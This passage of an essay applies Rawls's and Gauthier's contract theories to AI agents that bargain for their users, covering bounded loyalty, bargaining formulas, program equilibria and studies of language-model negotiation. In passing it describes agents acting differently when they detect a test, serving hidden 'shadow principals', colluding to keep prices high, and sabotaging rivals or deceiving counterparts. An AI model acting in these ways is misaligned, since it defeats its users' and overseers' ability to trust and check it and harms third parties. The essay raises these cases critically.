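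Built-in limits can still help a rule gain real support because they largely solve the assurance problem: a household can respect the cap without worrying that its rivals are cheating. Gabriel notes that, for Rawls, societies sometimes use force to uphold their institutions, so the grounds for those institutions should stand up to public scrutiny. Limits that users can't switch off need a public defence for the same reason. One practical check would be to ask users who understand the limits whether they would vote to keep them on everyone's agents, including their own.

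People might also get less practice at being fair. Rawls wants citizens to exercise their sense of justice knowingly and willingly, and someone whose agent handles every negotiation rarely has to resist the temptation to mislead a buyer. But they would still have to decide what to ask of the agent and which rules to vote for, and they would still deal with friends and colleagues themselves.

Impartial agents would have more trouble winning support. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a duty of impartial benevolence as an example of an unstable principle, because people would refuse to care as much for billions of strangers as for their families. A rule requiring impartial agents would be less demanding, since only the software has to be impartial. But a mother whose agent gave up her place to a needier household would probably exaggerate her own need next time, or switch to a loyal agent if she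 could. The rule would therefore last only if somebody prevented her from switching.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, Rawls later decided that an inconsistency in *A Theory of Justice* required him to rework his argument for stability. In the later version, people with different religions and philosophies can support the same principles for their own reasons. Users therefore wouldn't have to agree on why agents shouldn't lie, as long as each had a moral reason to support the rule against lying.

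### Equal standing and ranked agents

Rawls defines self-respect as a person's sense that their plans are worth carrying out and their confidence that they can carry them out. He writes that without it nothing may seem worth doing, so the parties would accept almost any other loss to avoid the social conditions that undermine it.

A guaranteed agent could support self-respect by making people more independent. A man who has to ask his brother-in-law to explain every letter from the benefits office depends on favours. With his own agent, he could find out what the office owes him and claim it. By publicly guaranteeing everyone an agent, society would also affirm that his claims deserve a competent hearing as much as anyone else's, just as giving him an equal vote affirms that his political opinions count.

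That affirmation is less convincing if richer people get better agents. A landlord who can tell that an application came from a free AI agent might consider it last. Rawls might not think that owning a cheap agent threatens self-respect. He says people feel regret when they lack a possession, but shame when they lack abilities or virtues that matter to them. But an agent writes on its user's behalf, so people who read a clumsy letter may think less of the user as well as the software.

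Rawls also thinks people can keep their self-respect despite large differences in talent, provided each has at least one community that values what they do and citizens treat one another as equals in public life. On this view, it matters little if some people have better agents for buying broadband, but a great deal if they have better agents in court or before a benefits tribunal. There, giving everyone equally good agents would do more for equal standing than guaranteeing a minimum and letting people buy better ones.

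Other people would rather have no agent, because they take pride in managing their own affairs. Rawls's Aristotelian Principle is that people normally enjoy using their developed abilities, especially in complex activities. Someone who has learned to haggle well would lose a source of satisfaction if shops dealt only with agents. The guarantee should therefore be a right to have an agent, with no duty to use it.

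### Being refused by a machine

Rawls's parties would accept a natural duty of mutual respect, which requires people to treat one another civilly and to be willing to explain their actions, especially when they overrule somebody's claims. The landlord of the 100 flats overrules the claims of 900 households at once. If software sends each household a polite refusal and no person looks at the applications, the households are treated civilly, but nobody takes responsibility for explaining the decision.

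An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, argues that governing people by prediction rather than justification may fall short of fairness in Rawls's sense. Treating people as free means treating them as entitled to make claims on their own behalf. A landlord's agent that ranks households by how likely they are to pay the rent on time may not treat them this way. An agent that applies a published rule, such as housing families from shelters first, can at least give a reason that a family could dispute.

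Adding a person to the process doesn't help if that person only reads out a score. The Prindle Institute observes that an institution might as well remove the human in that case. The person must be able to give reasons beyond the software's output and should also have the power to change the decision.

Dealing with software is sometimes easier on a person's self-respect than dealing with another person. Someone embarrassed by their debts may prefer to explain them to an agent, and an overworked official can be ruder than a program. The damage to self-respect is greatest when a household has to deal with a machine and cannot challenge a refusal that could leave it without a home.

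### Agents that write the rules

Agents might eventually negotiate the rules of society as well as individual deals. Ashrafian has proposed that an AI agent could draw up a social contract, because designers can build the agent without the personal interests that people have to set aside behind the veil.

This conflicts with Rawls's view that the terms of cooperation should come from an agreement among the people who will live by them. He also expects these people to use their sense of justice to build and maintain their institutions. Today's AI agents are not free and equal citizens, so they can't replace citizens in that agreement. Letting people amend the algorithm afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because they would need a fair way to choose the amendments, and if they had one, they could use it to choose the contract themselves.

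An AI system could still draft a rule of loyalty, provided that people could understand the draft, dispute it and reject it. If a philosopher at a desk can work out what Rawls's parties would choose, an AI system may be able to do so too. But a philosopher's conclusion has no authority over citizens who haven't had a chance to examine it, and an AI system's conclusion shouldn't either.

The same condition should apply to customs that agents develop among themselves. If millions of agents settled overnight on sharing rival applicants' court records, their users would be living under a rule none of them had chosen. A rule that one company writes and builds into everyone's agents would have the same fault, even if the rule was good.

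### Which rules survive

Unrestricted loyalty resembles what Rawls calls general egoism, under which everyone may advance their own aims as they please. He excludes general egoism before the parties choose, because it doesn't rank competing claims and leaves the outcome to "force and cunning". Laws such as those against fraud and theft do some of this ranking for agents. But in the contest for 100 flats, the agents' cunning could still decide most of the outcome.

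| Condition | Unrestricted loyalty | Bounded loyalty | Impartial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Fails where agents profit from deception | Survives if testers can check the limits and publish the results | Doubtful: the rule is easy to state, but its weighing of interests is hard to check |
| Stability | Fails if some people have no effective agent, and is doubtful even if everyone has one | Survives if users accept the limits and know that other agents keep them | Fails if people are free to switch to loyal agents |
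| Self-respect | Fails without a guaranteed agent, and is doubtful with one if better agents keep winning important contests | Survives if everyone has an adequate agent and a person answers for important decisions | Partly survives: everyone counts equally, but nobody has an advocate of their own |

Bounded loyalty does best, but each pass depends on something companies or governments would have to provide. Without published tests, for example, users and strangers would have only a company's word that its agents stay within their limits, and the company itself may not know whether they do.

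## Bargaining for mutual advantage through AI delegates

Rawls counts on people's sense of justice to keep fair rules in force. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that people would have reason to accept and keep such rules even if they cared nothing about one another. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he defends the traditional view of morality as a rational and impartial constraint on self-interest. Economists usually treat rationality as getting as much of what you want as you can, which makes any constraint look irrational. Gauthier replies that people who all pursue their own interests directly often end up worse off than they could have been.

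The contest for 100 flats works like this, and even purely selfish households would agree to cap what they spend on it. Gauthier holds that moral rules are the constraints purely selfish people would accept for their own benefit. His starting point suits AI agents because an agent with unrestricted loyalty treats strangers much as his selfish bargainers do.

Gauthier thinks a perfectly competitive market would need no moral constraints, since people would trade only what they own, without harming anyone outside the trade. He calls it a "morally free zone" and doesn't claim that real markets are like that. Where markets fall short of this, people have to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating.

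### Dividing the gains

Suppose a café owner, A, and a baker, B, could both gain from a supply deal. A's best possible deal is worth 100 points to A, and B's is worth 50 points to B. Across the deals in between, B loses half a point for every point A gains. Their fallback is no deal, which gives each of them zero. The points measure how much each person wants an outcome, and we can't compare A's points with B's.

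In Gauthier's account, each side first claims the best deal that leaves the other no worse off than their fallback. Each then gives up part of that claim. Someone's relative concession is the share of their possible gain that they give up:

(claim − share) / (claim − fallback)

It is 0 for a person who gives up nothing and 1 for a person who gives up everything. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession picks the deal in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Here, that means making the two concessions equal. If A gets x and B gets y,

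(100 − x)/100 = (50 − y)/50

The only deal on the line that satisfies this gives A 50 and B 25. Each has conceded half.

Now suppose A's agent spends the weekend finding another baker, which raises A's fallback to 40. B can no longer claim 50, because A would refuse any deal worth less than 40, and such a deal leaves B with at most 30. The equation becomes

(100 − x)/(100 − 40) = (30 − y)/(30 − 0)

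A now gets 70 and B gets 15. Each still concedes half of what they could have gained, but A is 20 points better off than before and B is 10 points worse off, even though the agent didn't have to haggle any better.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, the same measure that Levine and colleagues used to score agreements between people affected by an AI's decision. In both versions of the café deal, Nash's solution gives the same split as Gauthier's. The two differ when the line has a bend. Suppose both fallbacks are zero again, but B can never get more than 30. Nash's solution still gives A 50 and B 25, because that deal remains available and the limit removes only deals that nobody was going to choose. Gauthier's principle now gives A 62.5 and B 18.75, because the most B could gain is smaller.

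An agent could gain an advantage in bargaining by exaggerating its principal's best possible outcome. Gauthier rules this out by assuming that bargainers know each other's true preferences, but real agents rarely do. According to *Morals by Convention*, a detailed study of Gauthier's theory, he later adopted a principle closer to Nash's.

### When a stronger fallback is fair

Gauthier lets people bargain from what they have, as long as they didn't get it by making the other side worse off. This condition, which he adapts from John Locke and which is known as the proviso, "prohibits worsening the situation of another person, except to avoid worsening one's own".

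Finding a second baker passes the proviso because B's fallback is still zero, as it would be if A had never opened a café. B would rather have 25 points than 15, but the proviso doesn't entitle B to keep A as a customer.

The proviso disallows the gain if A's agent got those 40 points at B's expense, for example by copying B's recipes from a shared folder and selling them. If the theft also lowered B's fallback to −10, the formula would give A about 74 points and B about 13. Gauthier would have them bargain as if the theft had never happened, which brings the split back to 50 and 25.

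Theft is already illegal, but the proviso also covers some conduct that may be lawful. For example, an agent could ask B for dozens of quotes it doesn't intend to accept, so that B has no time to look for other customers. Unrestricted loyalty permits this wherever the law does, but under Gauthier's theory the agent's principal has no claim to the resulting advantage.

Gauthier uses a story to explain why a selfish person should give up an advantage they already have. Slave owners offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. The owners would save the cost of coercion, and the slaves would accept almost any improvement. But once free, the slaves would have no reason to keep their side of the deal. Similarly, a shop that accepts bad terms because an agent is flooding it with complaints will probably break them as soon as the complaints stop.

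This argument protects only people whose willing cooperation is worth having, and the proviso has other gaps. *Morals by Convention* describes an objection from the philosophers Hubin and Lambeth that a cruel slave owner could defend himself by saying his slaves would otherwise have had an even crueller owner. The company behind a biased shopping agent could likewise say that its users would otherwise have had a worse agent.

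The proviso is also hard to apply to the contest for flats. Any household that gets a flat leaves some other household worse off than if the winner had never applied. Gauthier can't mean to forbid that, since competitors in ordinary markets routinely do the same. The proviso applies more naturally to an agent that digs up a rival's court records, because the agent damages the rival's application instead of improving its own household's.

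### When keeping a deal pays

After making a fair deal, each side may still gain by breaking it. Gauthier contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser breaks a deal whenever they would gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps fair deals with people they expect to do the same, and otherwise pursues their own interests.

In Gauthier's numerical example, each person gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 1. Gauthier supposes people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition more accurately than by guessing, but not perfectly.

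Let r be the share of the population who are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, the constrained one is fooled and exploited with probability q. In all other meetings, both sides defect and get 1/3. The average results are then:

- Constrained maximiser: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
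- Straightforward maximiser: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The first is larger when

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population is cooperative, being trustworthy is the better strategy only when cooperators (constrained maximisers) recognise one another more than three times as often as defectors (straightforward maximisers) exploit them. Suppose cooperators recognise one another 90% of the time. If defectors fool them in 20% of meetings, cooperators average a payoff of 0.45 and defectors 0.40. If defectors fool them in 40% of meetings, cooperators average about 0.42 and defectors about 0.47.

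The ratio has to be above 11 if only a tenth of the population is cooperative, and above 101 if only a hundredth is. The first honest agents in a dishonest market would therefore need to be extremely good at recognising each other. A large company could make this easier by giving millions of agents the same disposition on the same day.

Critics object that a rational person who has already received the benefit of a deal should break it. Gauthier replies that we should ask which disposition it is rational to have, and then act on it even when breaking a particular deal would leave us better off. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that this reasoning may work only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. AI agents could come closer to that condition than people do, since developers choose many of the rules they follow. But the developers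 are strategic, and each of them might hope to sell the one agent that cheats.

### Agents that can read each other

Software might meet Gauthier's condition more easily than people can, because one program can examine another. Suppose each player in his example submits a program that reads the other player's program before deciding whether to cooperate. One possible program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2/3. A player who submitted anything else would get at most 1/3, so neither has a reason to switch. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

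Requiring an exact copy is fragile because a single extra space would prevent cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more flexible program. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without running a simulation. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating further. Each program above it then copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

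A program that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's program only 5% of the time. In Gauthier's terms, p is 1 and q is 0.05, so p/q is 20. The cooperative disposition would be advantageous if more than one program in 19 had it.

Real AI agents are much harder to inspect. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether it will keep a promise. Other agents could test it in simulation, but it might behave differently if it detected the test. A seller's agent that could run thousands of practice negotiations with a buyer's agent might also discover the most the buyer would pay.

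The other side also has to know that the program it examined is the one running. Secure hardware could certify the model, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. A program also can't commit its principal to actions the program doesn't control. For example, a buyer may not turn up to collect a sofa on Friday, even though their agent promised they would.

Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that some agents may serve the aims of "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, alongside those of their users. Two agents could then keep a deal perfectly even though it is bad for both users.

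Narrower commitments look more promising. An escrow service can hold the buyer's money until the sofa arrives, so neither side has to trust the other's model. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to make it cheaper to enforce contracts and verify identities. They also warn that one person could create many fake identities, which would undermine reputations because a cheat could open a new account. Some form of digital identity would help, as would the rule Pattison and colleagues propose, that agents should identify the people they act for.

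Reliable commitments can also harm outsiders. If two sellers' agents could read each other's code, they could check that both would keep prices high, and their customers would pay more. Agents that can commit to fair deals can also commit to threats, and in principle program equilibrium can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone, including very lopsided ones.

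### Putting a price on everyday harms

The most optimistic case for bargaining agents is Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Bargaining usually costs too much, so nobody negotiates with every lorry that passes their house. Krier thinks AI agents could handle such negotiations in the background for almost no money.

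In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent announces a price for diesel fumes on its street, and the truck either pays or goes another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop their prices to clear the road. Krier also imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition within moments to demand payment from a factory that wants to increase its emissions.

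Such bargains could solve a difficult problem for Scanlon. In the earlier example, 1,000 ticket resellers made $5,000 each while wasting $2.50 worth of time for each of 10 million other people. If each of those people paid 60 cents, each reseller could get $6,000 to stop. Everyone would be better off, and we wouldn't have to add up small complaints to justify the result.

That deal has two weaknesses. Each ticket buyer would rather let the others pay, so the agents would need a way to hold one another to the agreement. Worse, another thousand people might set up ticket-watching agents next year just to collect the money for stopping. Gauthier's proviso suggests a better starting point, because the resellers profit by wasting other people's time. If they had to compensate the buyers instead, they would owe $25 million but earn only $5 million, so they would stop.

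Who holds the right at the start affects who gets rich, and it can also change the outcome. Suppose driving down the street saves the truck £3, and the family would want £5 to put up with the fumes. If the family has a right to clean air, the truck takes another route. If the truck has a right to drive there, the family must offer at least £3 to keep it away, so a family that can spare only £1 has to breathe the fumes.

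Krier recognises this problem. He calls the initial assignment of rights a constitutional choice, and would start from existing law and change it through democratic politics. He also proposes public funding for basic agents, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions. A publicly funded agent would ensure the family's objection reached the truck, but it wouldn't give the family £3.

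Holdouts are another difficulty. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each has a reason to demand an enormous sum. Krier would have the owners privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and let software turn these figures into a single offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating would then only risk losing the deal, but the owner with the highest minimum could still gain by it. If three owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £40,000, the common price has to be at least £40,000. The third owner could claim £50,000 and get it if the developer was willing to pay £150,000 in total. Krier suggests charging people who keep naming excessive prices, which should reduce the problem.

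Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious than Krier about the overall effect. Applications that take little effort can flood employers and make it harder to find the right candidate, and firms may respond to well-informed agents with more confusing prices. Agents that learn exactly what people want could improve matching but also help firms charge each person as much as they will pay. Shahidi and colleagues think it is still an open question who will receive the efficiency gains.

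They also describe an early version of pricing small harms. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, has introduced a tool that lets site owners charge automated visitors for each page they fetch. An agent that had to pay for its hundredth search would have a reason to stop, even if it served only its principal's interests.

Under Krier's rule of loyalty, the law sets the outer limits on an agent's conduct, the provider's terms of service add more, and within those limits the agent advocates tirelessly for its user. He expects competition between providers to reward loyalty to users. But the people harmed by an agent's conduct usually aren't its provider's customers, so competition may do little to protect them. If they have no agent to set a price for using their street, the truck may be diverted there.

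### How language models bargain

Gauthier's bargainers know what everyone wants and divide the gains according to their claims and fallbacks, but language models don't bargain this way. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in three bargaining games. In one, a seller valued an item at 40 and a buyer at 60, and neither knew the other's figure. If they knew both figures and cared only about money, Nash's solution and Gauthier's principle would each set the price at 50.

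The models didn't converge on a common strategy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. When copies of the same model bargained with each other over items of varying value, the opening offer strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Opening offers also clustered at round numbers such as 50, even when the seller's valuation varied.

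*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares nine models with a more demanding benchmark, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which describes how two fully rational bargainers would behave if each drew the right conclusions from the other's offers. In each negotiation, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. Across 9,840 negotiations, the models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting losses from delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Under the experiment's penalties for delay, the extra rounds destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

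The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the best models never did. These losses matter for Gauthier's test because a deal that leaves someone below their fallback isn't mutually advantageous. Ordinary software can easily prevent them by checking whether a contract loses money before the agent signs it.

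Fair division is harder to secure. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. How patient each agent was instructed to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain. Principals can change this instruction at will, so they all have a reason to ask for patience. If they all do, they may just wait longer for the same deals.

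The split depended partly on which model each side had, as in Anthropic's office market, and partly on how the instructions were worded. Neither the model nor the wording is a claim or a fallback in Gauthier's sense, so a bargain between today's agents is poor evidence of what Gauthier's bargainers would accept.

### A bargain over loyalty itself

We can apply Gauthier's test to the rules of loyalty using the earlier invented scores. With paid human advocates as the baseline, people with strong agents scored 70, people with ordinary ones 40 and people with no effective agent 30. People know which group they are in, and each group will refuse a rule that leaves it below its baseline score.

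| Rule | Strong agent | Ordinary agent | No effective agent | Who refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted loyalty | 100 | 60 | 20 | People with no effective agent |
| Unrestricted loyalty with a guaranteed agent | 95 | 60 | 41 | Nobody |
| Bounded loyalty with a guaranteed agent | 75 | 58 | 45 | Nobody |
| Impartial agents | 55 | 50 | 47 | People with strong agents |

Both remaining rules guarantee everyone an agent. The three groups can claim at most 95, 60 and 45 points respectively without driving another group away. Under bounded loyalty, the people with strong agents would give up 20 of their possible 25 points of gain, a relative concession of 80%. Under unrestricted loyalty with a guarantee, the largest relative concession is about 27%, made by the people who had no effective agent before. Gauthier's principle therefore favours unrestricted loyalty with a guarantee.

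If the parties can compromise between the two rules, Gauthier's principle selects a point about a quarter of the way towards bounded loyalty, with scores of 90, 59.5 and 42. The largest concession is then 20%. Gauthier's bargainers would therefore agree to weaker limits than most parties behind a veil would, because people with strong agents know what they stand to lose.

The proviso could push the result further towards bounded loyalty. People with strong agents can't include in their claim any of the 95 points that come from deceiving other people or sabotaging their alternatives, though they can include points that come from better research and skilful haggling.

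### People with nothing to offer

The people at the bottom of the table get a guaranteed agent only if the others need their agreement, because otherwise they have nothing to bargain with. The proviso might restore them to their baseline of 30, on the grounds that other people's agents had made them worse off, but it wouldn't give them an agent. Gauthier accepts that his theory has no place for duties that merely transfer benefits from one person to another without expectation of return.

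*Morals by Convention* illustrates how harsh this can be with Gauthier's case of a starving woman who may not take even the crumbs from a rich man's table. The proviso doesn't require him to help, because he didn't cause her hunger. Gauthier doesn't defend the man's conduct as morally good. One reply is that such extreme inequality probably results from past violations of the proviso, but *Morals by Convention* objects that the theory offers no way to correct those violations now.

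Another reply concerns people who can't negotiate, such as small children or people with severe mental disabilities. Eggers points out that the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is purely hypothetical, so being unable to consent doesn't by itself exclude anyone. That is a good answer for people who can contribute but can't negotiate, and an AI agent might even negotiate for them. But the answer doesn't help people who have nothing that others want.

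Gauthier also argues that his principles are impartial. He imagines a chooser at the "Archimedean point" who knows what people are like and what they can do, but not which of them she will be. He thinks she would choose the same principles as his bargainers. But if she might be the starving woman, she would have a strong reason to insist on a right to help, which his bargainers would refuse.

AI could leave many more people in this position. Gauthier's test protects most adults because others need their work. Suppose the café owner's agent finds software and machinery that can replace the baker almost perfectly, raising A's fallback from 40 to 95. A's share rises to 97.5 and B's falls to 1.25. The proviso allows this, since A has only found an alternative and hasn't taken anything from B. If every possible customer could replace B this way, even a brilliant negotiating agent could do little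 for B.

Legal rights would still give such people something to trade. In Krier's example, the residents near the factory can demand payment because they have a right to refuse the pollution, whether or not anyone wants to employ them. A right to an agent, or to a share of what AI produces, would give them more to trade. But people who are already secure have little selfish reason to grant new rights to those they don't need.

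Later in life, in essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier gave up the view that rational people maximise their own interests when dealing with others. He argued that they should instead play their part in a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. He also renamed his bargaining principle "maximin proportionate gain". Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees with him that the orthodox theory of rational choice can't justify that principle.

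The revision gives people a more direct reason to keep agreements, since cooperating no longer has to be the best way to get what they want. The revision does less for people with nothing to offer. An outcome in which the rich man keeps all his food is also Pareto-optimal, because feeding the woman would take a few crumbs from him.
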